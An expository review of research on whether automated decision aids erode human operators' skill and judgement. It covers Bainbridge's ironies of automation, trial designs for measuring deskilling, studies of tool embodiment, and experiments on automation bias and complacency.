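# Whether automated decision aids change the judgement and skill of their human operators

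## What is being asked and how it is measured

Automated decision aids give a person an alert, a score or a recommendation and leave the final decision to that person. Examples include cockpit warnings, software that marks suspicious spots on scans, risk scores that judges read before bail hearings, and chatbots that propose lines of code. Employers and regulators usually keep a person involved because someone has to notice when the aid is wrong and do the work when it is missing or broken. Automation researchers have long worried that people who work with an aid every day may lose the ability to do either, and researchers in aviation, medicine, law and education have each studied the question.

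The worry about decision aids raises two questions. The first is about users' judgement while the aid is on, including whether they still weigh the evidence and whether they do the task better or worse than they would without help. This concerns assisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the aid. The second is about their skill once the aid is off, which requires testing unassisted performance, meaning how well the same person does the same task without help.

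The two questions can have opposite answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online twelve fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". With the chatbot, this group solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

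Part of that gap may be an artefact of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak controls but kept weak participants who had copied the chatbot's answers. They repeated the experiment with an unaided pretest for screening and analysed 585 participants. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). Both sessions took about a quarter of an hour, so neither experiment tested skills built over years. They do show that people can do better than a control group while they have an aid and worse once it is removed.

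Scores achieved with an automated aid can be a poor guide to performance without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which players with an AI assistant finished a game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without one. In later rounds without the assistant, they had no reliable advantage. Across 97 participants, those who scored higher with help tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Players' self-ratings were also a poor guide, since after an unassisted round, those who had earlier had the assistant rated their own success higher than the others did.

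### Deskilling of people and deskilling of jobs

The loss of ability is usually called deskilling, but the word has an older meaning that causes confusion. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman described how managers redesigned work so that it needed less skill. Following the engineer Frederick Taylor, they moved planning, calculation and design from the workshop to an office, and left workers to carry out detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception and execution. *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024), a retrospective, recounts how the book became the founding text of what sociologists call labour process theory.

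Deskilling in Braverman's sense happens to jobs, and a job can be deskilled even if the people doing it lose no skill. Braverman pointed out that many of the people who filled the simplified jobs came from farms and had never known the craft. Workers can also lose skill while their jobs stay the same, as when a pilot's hand-flying fades but the job still demands as much hand-flying skill as before.

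Writers on AI often confuse the two meanings. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, define deskilling as the degradation of competencies a clinician already had, then say this "aligns with" Braverman's notion, which is about the fragmentation of work. The AI company Anthropic, in a January 2026 report on how people use its model Claude, asked whether that use might foreshadow a "net-deskilling effect on many jobs". That question uses Braverman's meaning, and no test of a worker's ability would answer it. From here on, deskilling means a person's loss of an existing skill through use of an aid.

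Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place because an aid did the work during training. Natali and colleagues call this "upskilling inhibition". According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the term together with deskilling and mis-skilling, which is faulty reasoning that a person picks up from an aid's errors. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on these terms, associates never-skilling with formative training and deskilling with experienced clinicians.

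Studies of deskilling and never-skilling need different comparisons. Deskilling should show as a fall from a person's earlier unassisted score. Never-skilling can't be detected this way, because a trainee has no meaningful earlier score and their results may even rise from month to month. It can be detected only by comparison with trainees who learned without the aid.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason to expect deskilling comes from industrial process control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from the observation that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator. The operator's job is then essentially to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

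Taking over from automation requires both manual skill and knowledge of the process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. Bainbridge claims that this manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own poor corrections. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that those running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of it, whereas someone called to an emergency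 has no time to do this.

People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments have shown that even motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens. And when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more dimensions, the person can't check them step by step in real time.

Operators take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual actions. They then need to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation has left them out of practice and they are suddenly busy, which is the irony behind the title of Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a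 person, might therefore need the greatest spending on training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, although nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of.

Strauch (2017), in a tribute to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016 and linked its argument to accidents that had happened since. Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment. It cites studies on novices' overshooting and the limits of vigilance, but gives no figures for how fast an unused skill fades. Strauch also points out that even a fully proficient operator would struggle when automation fails. A botched takeover is therefore weak evidence of lost skill unless we know how an operator in full practice would have handled the same emergency.

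It is also unclear how far an argument about machines that do the whole task applies to decision aids, which leave the person to decide every case. Bainbridge did remark that an operator who follows advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'", but that must depend on how people use the aid. A doctor still gets practice if they form an opinion before looking at the software's, but may not if they look at the software's first.

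### Four effects and an invented example

To find out, a study has to keep apart several things that "the effect of the aid" lumps together. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer the cleanest set of definitions. Their starting point is that a person's result on a given case depends on whether the aid is on for that case and also on whether it was on for earlier ones. Write Yₜ(past, now) for the average result at time t, where "past" is either *never* or *always* and "now" is *on* or *off*. The four effects are differences between such averages:

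- global effect: τₜ = Yₜ(always, on) − Yₜ(never, off)
- immediate effect: δₜ = Yₜ(never, on) − Yₜ(never, off)
- habituation effect: Δₜ = Yₜ(always, on) − Yₜ(never, on)
- skilling effect: λₜ = Yₜ(always, off) − Yₜ(never, off)

The global effect is the difference between always having the aid and never having it. The immediate effect is the aid's effect on someone using it for the first time. The habituation effect compares long-time users with first-time users while both have the aid. The skilling effect compares people who have had the aid until now with people who never had it, while neither group has the aid. Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative skilling effect as deskilling and a positive one as "upskilling".

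Adding the immediate and habituation effects makes the term Yₜ(never, on) cancel, which leaves the global effect: δₜ + Δₜ = τₜ.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose doctors are judging scans, and the figures are the percentages they get right.

| Earlier cases | Aid off now | Aid on now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 70% | 80% |
| Always had the aid | 66% | 76% |

The immediate effect is +10 points (80 − 70). The habituation effect is −4 (76 − 80), perhaps because the doctors have stopped checking the aid for mistakes. The global effect is the sum of the two, +6, so a hospital that looked only at assisted results would be right to keep the aid. The skilling effect is −4 (66 − 70), which the hospital wouldn't discover until the software failed and the doctors had to work without it.

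On that day its doctors would fall from 76% to 66%. Four of those ten points are lost skill. The other six are the benefit of the aid, which doctors would lose even if their own skill were unchanged. In symbols, the drop is τₜ − λₜ, here 6 − (−4) = 10. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a framework for studying people who check claims with AI, calls this kind of drop the tool-removal cost and warns that, despite the name, it measures neither skill loss nor dependence.

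The two fours in the example are a coincidence. Users can grow careless with the aid on but keep their unassisted skill, which makes habituation negative and the skilling effect zero. An aid that harms at first and helps later probably needs a training period before anyone uses it on real cases. If an aid helps at first and then helps less, its users either trust it too much or have begun to ignore it. The numbers don't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the users.

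A negative skilling effect also needs careful interpretation, because the people without the aid were doing the task by hand and may have been getting better at it. As Trattner points out, doing worse than people who practised unaided does not show that anyone got worse than they were before. Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, found what Wang and Baiocchi would call a skilling effect of −17 points, then −6 in the repeat, but the control group had just worked through a dozen fraction problems unaided. The chatbot's users may have missed that practice without losing any skill they had. A negative effect more plausibly means deskilling in an established professional and may well mean never-skilling in a learner, but telling the two apart requires a baseline.

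The skilling effect is defined for the first case after people lose the aid, when surprise or irritation could lower their results. Trattner suggests that researchers wait and then test people on material they have not seen.

### Why the usual trials miss the skilling effect

A common way to test a decision aid is to decide at random, for each case, whether the doctor sees the algorithm's output. This design is sound for a drug, because giving a pill to one patient has no effect on the next. With a decision aid, the same doctor sees both patients and carries any habits formed by using the aid into cases without it.

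In the invented example, suppose the trial's doctors have the aid on half their cases and have drifted halfway towards the habituated figures, scoring 78% with the aid and 68% without it. The trial would report a benefit of 10 points, but the true gain from moving every case to the aid is 6 points. The trial also could not detect the lost skill, because none of its doctors still scores 70% unaided to serve as a comparison.

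The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi worked out its size for three simple models of how users change, all of which assume that unassisted skill stays put. In one, users develop automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking, and agree with the aid more the more they have seen of it. Over a long trial the error in the estimated global effect approaches

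−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of cases with the aid on, μ is the share of cases on which the aid is right, and β is how much full exposure raises the chance that the user agrees with it. The factor (1 − p) is there because users who see the aid on only some of their cases form only part of the habit. With p at one half, μ at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points: in this model, deferring to an aid that is usually right pays off. If users instead tire of wrong alerts and stop listening, the trial overstates the benefit. A researcher who doesn't know how the users changed therefore can't correct the figure afterwards.

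Randomising people instead of cases, so that some always have the aid and others never do, removes this error and gives the global effect efficiently. It still can't split that effect into its immediate and habituated parts, and with the aid never switched off for those who have it, it is silent on skill. Wang and Baiocchi's proposal is to add people who start late and people who stop early, at staggered times. They call it a stepped double wedge, after the stepped wedge trials familiar in medicine, which stagger only the starts. Here are four of the groups in a trial with four time points:

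| Group | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | on | on | on | on |
| Never | off | off | off | off |
| Starts at 3 | off | off | on | on |
| Stops at 3 | on | on | off | off |

The column for time 3 contains all four averages. The third group is using the aid for the first time, and the fourth has just lost it. Further groups that start or stop using the aid at times 2 and 4 provide the same four averages for those columns. Because every comparison is made within one column, changes that affect everybody, such as a harder run of patients, cancel out.

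The staggered design needs many participants because each time point needs its own group starting or stopping use of the aid, so each comparison rests on a fraction of the total. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately than coin-tossing only above about 175 decision-makers when habits formed strongly (β = 0.2), and above about 3,700 when they formed weakly (β = 0.05). Doctors also talk to each other, and if their opinions of the aid spread, whole clinics may have to start and stop together, which raises the number of participants needed further.

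Few trials are nearly that large. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026 and found 274, with a median of 89 decision-makers making 28 decisions each. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases. In every trial, at least some people encountered the aid repeatedly, yet only 51 of the 274 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or persisted after the aid was removed. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the searching and screening, and the one human reviewer overruled the tool's classification on this point 36 times. Even after a generous correction, most trials would provide no evidence about what users can do once the aid is off, so much of the evidence on that question has to come from weaker designs, such as comparing the same people before and after an aid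 is introduced.

The framework doesn't fully cover chatbots, because it assumes an aid that gives a single recommendation and stays fixed throughout the trial. A chatbot's answers depend on what the user asks, and it can adapt to the user as the user adapts to it. The four averages still make sense for a chatbot, but "always had the aid" no longer describes one treatment, since two people with the same access may have used it quite differently.

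## How canes and other hand tools become part of perception

A person can depend on a tool all day without anyone suspecting a loss of skill. The usual example is a blind person's cane. A beginner feels pressure and jolts in the palm and has to work out what caused them, while a practised user feels the kerb. Philosophers and psychologists say such a user has absorbed the tool, meaning that the user attends to what the tool touches rather than to the tool itself. Sighted people do this too. Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, quote the psychologist William James, who thought a surgeon seems to perceive the end of the knife and a duellist the tip of the rapier.

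The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the best-known account of the cane in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He argued that a blind man who is used to his stick feels things at its tip and no longer perceives the stick itself as an object. The man does not calculate where an object is from the length of the stick and the angle of his arm. If anything, he knows how long the stick is from the things he can reach with it. Merleau-Ponty likened this to a driver steering through a gap without comparing its width with the car's.

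Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, explained the same experience in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail, and so has focal awareness of it. They also feel the handle against their palm, and these feelings guide the next blow, but they don't attend to the feelings for their own sake. Polanyi called this subsidiary awareness. It differs from being unconscious of the feelings, since someone with a numb hand would hammer badly. A cane user has subsidiary awareness of the jolts in their hand and focal awareness of the kerb. Polanyi held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist who starts attending to their fingers instead of the music may get confused and have to stop.

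Both men described experience without doing experiments. "Part of the body" could just be a figure of speech, so neuroscientists have looked for something in the brain that corresponds to it. They have mostly studied the body schema and peripersonal space. The body schema is the brain's running record of the body's shape and posture, which it uses to control movement. Peripersonal space is the space immediately around the body, where the brain combines touch with sight and sound.

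### Rakes, grabbers and rods

The first strong evidence came from monkeys. Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996), in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, trained macaques to retrieve food with a rake and recorded single neurons in a brain region where touch and vision converge. Many of these neurons respond both to touch on one part of the body and to objects seen near it. A neuron's visual receptive field is the area in which a visible object makes it fire.

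Monkeys took at least two weeks to learn to use a rake, according to a review by Maravita and Iriki (2004), *Tools for the body (schema)*. After that, five minutes of raking in food changed how some of their neurons responded. Neurons with a touch field on the hand had responded only to things near the hand, but now responded to things anywhere along the rake. Neurons with touch fields around the shoulder and neck had covered the space within the arm's reach, and now covered the space within the rake's reach. Neither area expanded when a monkey merely held the rake, so holding a long object can't explain the change.

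Iriki and colleagues concluded that the rake had joined the monkey's body schema. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016), in *Tool-use: An open window into body representation and its plasticity*, interpret the result differently. The neurons' fields had grown to cover the space that the monkey could now reach, which suggests a change in peripersonal space, the space near the body, but not necessarily in the body schema.

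Patients with brain damage provide some similar evidence. Maravita and Iriki describe a woman whose injury made her neglect one side of the space close to her. When she marked the midpoint of a nearby line, she put the mark too far to the right. On distant lines, she did not make this error with a laser pointer, but she did with a long stick. Reaching the line with a stick apparently made her brain treat far space as near, so she neglected one side of it too. Another patient often missed a touch on the left hand if a light flashed on the right at the same moment. The patient missed 77% of touches when the flash was near the right hand and 35% when it was farther away. With the distant flash, the patient missed 58% while holding a stick that reached it and 31% when the stick lay on the table out of the hand. These are single cases, but they are hard to explain by the mere sight of a stick.

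Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009), in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, tested whether healthy people move differently after using a tool. Participants grasped a block 35 cm away by hand, then with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then by hand again, while a motion-tracking system recorded their movements. After using the grabber, the 14 people in the first experiment reached for the block more slowly with the bare hand, and their top speed was lower and came later, but their fingers closed on the block in the same way as before. A second group of 18 people showed almost the same pattern. In both groups the change also affected pointing, which they had never done with the grabber. A third group of 17 trained with a wrist weight as heavy as the grabber and showed no change, so the tool's weight doesn't account for the slowing.

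In a fourth experiment, 12 blindfolded people pointed with their left hand to where they had felt a touch on their right arm. After using the grabber, they placed the elbow and the middle fingertip farther apart than before, as though the arm had grown (p = 0.03).

The neurobiologist Michael Arbib, quoted in Dolgin's news report on the study, *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, doubted this interpretation. He suspected that people who have just done an awkward task move less confidently and therefore more slowly. Cardinali replied that participants had handled the grabber well from the start. The test with a wrist weight only partly addresses Arbib's objection, because grasping with a weighted wrist is not awkward in the same way as using a grabber. However, the slowing does match how people with naturally longer arms reach. Loss of confidence also can't easily explain why blindfolded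 people would place the elbow and fingertip farther apart, although that finding comes from only a dozen people.

None of this tests whether people feel things through the tool, as James and the philosophers described. Miller, Montroni and colleagues came closer in *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (2018). They had people hold a wooden rod and asked where along its length an object had touched it. People located the contact accurately in five experiments, four with ten participants each and one with twenty.

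The information is in the vibration. A struck rod vibrates in several patterns at once, called modes, and its displacement at position x and time t is the sum of them:

u(x, t) = Σ aₙ(t) wₙ(x)

Here wₙ(x) is the shape of the nth mode and aₙ(t) is its size at time t, which shrinks as the vibration dies away. A blow at position l starts each mode with an amplitude proportional to wₙ(l)/ωₙ, where ωₙ is the mode's frequency. Each mode has points where the rod stays still, and a blow at one of those points doesn't excite that mode. The mixture of modes that reaches the hand therefore depends on where the blow fell. In a uniform rod, the mode shapes don't depend on the material, which helps explain why Miller and colleagues' participants could do the task with an unfamiliar rod.

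The participants were more accurate when they moved the rod against the object themselves than when the object struck the rod, partly because they relaxed their grip as they made contact, which let the vibration last longer. In a sixth experiment, Miller and colleagues gave people a rod that was rigid for half its length and foam for the rest, without telling them. They could not locate contacts on the foam half, where the vibrations no longer matched what they expected of a rod. People therefore interpret what they feel through a tool, even if they aren't aware of it, and they rely on assumptions about how the tool behaves.

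### The attention objection

Many studies of tools and peripersonal space measure how much a light or sound affects a person's response to a touch on the hand. If a distant light interferes more when a tool reaches it, researchers often conclude that the space around the hand has stretched. But people also pay more attention to places where they expect to act, so the tool may only be drawing attention to its working end.

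In *Tool-use: capturing multisensory spatial attention or extending multisensory peripersonal space?*, Holmes, Sanabria and colleagues (2007) tested whether using a tool shifts attention or extends peripersonal space, the space immediately around the body. They ran five experiments with 120 healthy people. When participants held one tool, on the right, lights on the right affected their judgement of touches more than lights on the left. When they held a tool in each hand, this difference disappeared. Holmes and colleagues concluded that using a tool shifts attention to the side where its tip is, and that their results were incompatible with an extended peripersonal space.

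Another test is whether the space around the hand extends to the middle of the tool. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* sets out three possibilities that Holmes had distinguished. The space might stretch along the whole tool, a new patch might appear at the working end, or the original patch might move there from the hand. Only a stretched space should include the shaft. Holmes's group put lights beside the handle, the shaft and the tip, and found that lights on the same side as the touch interfered more at the hand and the tip, but not reliably in between. This counts against stretching, at least in the literal sense. But Holmes later re-analysed seven experiments that used this task, and found effects so small and statistical power so low that the task itself came into question.

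Ronga, Galigani and colleagues (2021), in *Seeming confines*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of tool use and attention. Twenty people attended two sessions a week apart. They spent 20 minutes of one session pulling in plastic cubes with a 145 cm rake, and 20 minutes of the other comparing patterns on a screen 145 cm away, which kept their attention on the same distance without a tool. After each task they pressed a key when they felt a faint shock on the right hand, sometimes accompanied by a tone from a loudspeaker either beside the hand or 145 cm from it. After the screen task, near tones sped up their responses more than far tones did. After raking, this difference was significantly smaller, as was the corresponding difference in their brain activity.

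This is a reasonable reply, but the sample was small, and Ronga and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. The tool was also not the only difference between the tasks, because raking involves 20 minutes of vigorous movement towards a distant target, unlike watching a screen. The experiment makes it unlikely that a simple shift of gaze or interest explains the result, but it does not show whether the brain represents the rake as part of the body or just treats distant things as reachable.

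The objection is weaker against the other findings. Attention to the tip of a grabber doesn't obviously explain why someone's arm still feels longer after they have put the grabber down, and attention alone couldn't enable anyone to locate a blow on a rod. The objection also does little to weaken Polanyi's claim that a skilled user attends to the far end of the tool. It does cast doubt on the stronger claim that the brain comes to represent the tool as part of the body.

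### What remains when the tool is put down

Most of the known effects fade quickly. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* reports that the monkeys' visual fields shrank again once they went back to taking food by hand. Maravita and Iriki describe a group of patients in whom the effect of practising with a tool vanished after they held it for a period without using it. Another patient temporarily noticed touches on the affected hand more easily after ten minutes of reaching with a rake, and the improvement lasted longer after longer practice.

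Cardinali and colleagues found that the changes in reaching lasted for at least the 10 to 15 minutes of testing that followed. Without the tool, people took slightly longer to complete the movement. They were just as accurate and still grasped the block, so the change is better described as an after-effect than as deskilling.

Experiments this short can't rule out the gradual loss of unused skills that Bainbridge described in process operators, but there is less reason to expect it with a grabber. The user still has to judge the distance, aim the arm and correct the movement on the way, so they keep using most of the skills they need without the tool.

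Researchers have studied longer use of sensory substitution devices, whose unfamiliar signals present information from one sense through another. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported on a chair that turned a camera's picture into vibrations on a blind person's back. With practice, users who controlled the camera themselves perceived objects as being in front of them instead of on their skin, so the vibrations had become subsidiary in Polanyi's sense.

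Sensory augmentation adds information that people don't normally sense. The feelSpace belt, which Saskia Nagel and colleagues developed in Osnabrück, has a compass and a ring of small motors around the waist, and only the motor facing north vibrates. In their first trial, published in 2005, adults wore it for six weeks. The belt improved their performance on tests of orientation, but only half of them reported that their experience of space had changed qualitatively. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* describes how wearers stopped noticing the vibration over several weeks while still using it to keep their sense of direction. It also describes how blind people who had worn the belt for a long time were better at pointing back to the start of a complicated path when they had it on.

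*Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* reports that some sighted wearers said they felt sure of "never getting lost again". Expectation may account for some of that confidence, since wearers know they have the belt on. These results with the belt on show that people can learn to use a new signal without attending to it. They don't show whether months of wearing the belt would leave someone better or worse at finding north without it.

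### Passing on a signal and delivering a conclusion

The belt, the cane and the rod all pass on a signal that the user must interpret. A person wearing the belt, for example, knows which way north is but still has to work out the way home. A satellite navigation system works out the route and gives the driver the next turn, so the driver needs to interpret the surroundings only to find that turn.

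A cane helps only if its user interprets what it transmits, so using it is also practice in interpreting. Users can check their interpretation by tapping again from another angle, for example when they can't tell whether the cane has hit a kerb or a loose stone. This doesn't catch every mistake, as the foam rod showed, but it uses the same tool and skill as the original judgement.

A person who receives a conclusion from a decision aid can simply agree with it. To check it, they have to go back to evidence that the aid did not pass on. Judging that evidence takes a skill that, as Bainbridge noted, people don't practise when they just follow advice. Polanyi's distinction also applies differently to a risk score than to a cane. The jolts from a cane are clues through which the user attends to the kerb, but a bare risk score contains no such clues about the person it describes, so getting used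 to the score may help the user read it faster without helping them understand that person.

Decision aids, as defined at the start, deliver conclusions, though some leave more to the user than others. A new scanner, by contrast, gives doctors images that they must learn to read. Software that marks a suspicious spot on such an image does part of the reading for them, but they still have to decide what the spot is. Software that names a disease leaves them less to do. Even a tool that only passes on a signal may not protect every older skill. A doctor who can look at an organ on an ultrasound screen gets practice in reading ultrasound, but perhaps less in feeling for the organ by hand.

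## How people judge when an automated monitor is sometimes wrong

In research for NASA in the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used simulated cockpits to study automation bias, the habit of relying on an aid instead of checking for oneself. They looked for omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows the aid's wrong advice although better evidence is available. Following a faulty instruction doesn't count as bias if nothing else in the cockpit contradicts it.

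### Eighty students and an imperfect monitor

In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, a gauge went into its red zone, or three gauges did so together. Each student faced 100 of these events.

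Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 of the events, silent on six, and wrong about another six. The experimenters had warned these students that the monitor could miss events or give faulty directives, and that the gauges and map were always right. The other students had the same events and instruments but no monitor. These are the average numbers of events that each group got right:

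| Events | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 on which its directive was wrong | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. Students with the monitor still got more right overall, because it helped so much with the other 88 events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without the aid "out-performed" those who had it, but that is true only of the events on which the monitor failed.

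Skitka gives no unaided figure for the six wrong directives. The "about 6" in the table is the unaided students' total minus the other two rows. The scoring probably explains why students who got only 82% of the ordinary events right have a perfect score here. Skitka counted a commission error only when a student did what the monitor had directed, which students who saw no directive could hardly do. On the six unannounced events, pressing any button counted as noticing, even if it was the wrong one. The table therefore somewhat overstates the unaided students' accuracy on these twelve events. The scoring doesn't explain the gap in omission errors, since Skitka scored both groups' misses in the same way.

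The experiment rules out some simple explanations of the omission errors. The events weren't too hard to notice, because students without the monitor noticed 97% of them. General carelessness or boredom would have affected both groups. Students with the monitor also didn't think it was infallible. Although they had relied on it heavily, they estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, on average, when both figures were 94%.

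Beliefs about the monitor mattered to some extent. Students who thought it had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), and those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more (0.66). Skitka's commentary states the link with perceived reliability backwards, but the table of correlations is clear. But the students answered these questions after flying, so some may have rated the monitor poorly because they had caught its mistakes.

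### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who obeyed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked at it and believed the monitor instead. Skitka's group tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios in which nobody could overlook the contrary evidence. In one, 70 students imagined they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. A computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, each with different stated odds that the computer and the gauges were correct.

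Students' choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Two more groups, one imagining a car with an oil warning (69 students) and the other an overheating nuclear reactor (61 students), also had no overall preference for the computer. Because people who had both pieces of information weighed them sensibly, Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to look at the gauges.

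In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated a need to act and the other showed nothing wrong. Students tended to side with the source that indicated a need to act, whether it was the computer or the gauges, most clearly when acting was safe or when doing nothing might be dangerous. The flight simulator's monitor always recommended an action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting rather than special deference to a computer.

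People who can weigh two stated percentages at a desk might still discount a gauge when they are busy. Testing this directly requires a record of what they looked at. For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The important readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the computer could log what each student checked. Fourteen students diagnosed faults by hand throughout, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed faults for them. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

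Eighteen of the 42 students using the aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped something they needed to check, but the other 11 had opened every reading needed to expose the mistake. Students who caught the mistake had slowed down and spent longer on each reading, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of those who followed the aid had looked at the readings without taking them in.

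A second experiment tested this with 88 students. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything and five had. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of the four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

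Recall is an imperfect test of what someone noticed, because people may reconstruct a memory to fit a decision they have already made. The students' pace in the first experiment is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on memory. Together the experiments suggest that Skitka was right to doubt that people knowingly discount good evidence, but wrong to infer that they don't look at it. Many look, but expect the evidence to agree with the automation and don't notice when it doesn't.

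The philosophers Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) draw a similar distinction in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* They call the bias weak when people follow an aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong when they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, and argue that in the strong form a person defers to the machine and stops exercising their own judgement. Manzey's students who looked without noticing don't fit either category well. They consulted the evidence, so they weren't negligent in the ordinary sense, but they didn't realise that it contradicted the aid. Only one of the 11 students in the second experiment clearly showed the strong form.

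### Competition for attention

In this research, complacency means monitoring an automated system less. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure its effect on performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

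After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so predictability seems to matter as well as an excellent record. When people only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They monitored it less when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

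Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined this work with the research on decision aids. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that in both, people withdraw attention from the evidence that would reveal an automated system's mistake. How much they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the system.

Manzey and colleagues described how this might develop with experience. Each time an aid proves right, its user trusts it a little more and makes less effort to check it. Since the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, which encourages the user to check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. Their second experiment tested this by exposing half the students to a wrong diagnosis at the start. These students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they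 went on checking 97% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. When the aid was wrong again at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed it, against nine of the 44 who had not.

Only the result for failures supports the theory. If every correct diagnosis makes people less careful, more of them should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Among the students who had seen no earlier failure, three of 22 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses and six of 22 after five. These numbers are too small to show that a longer run of successes made students more careful, but they don't suggest that it made them less careful. However, the students worked for only several hours, and carelessness may take months to become a habit.

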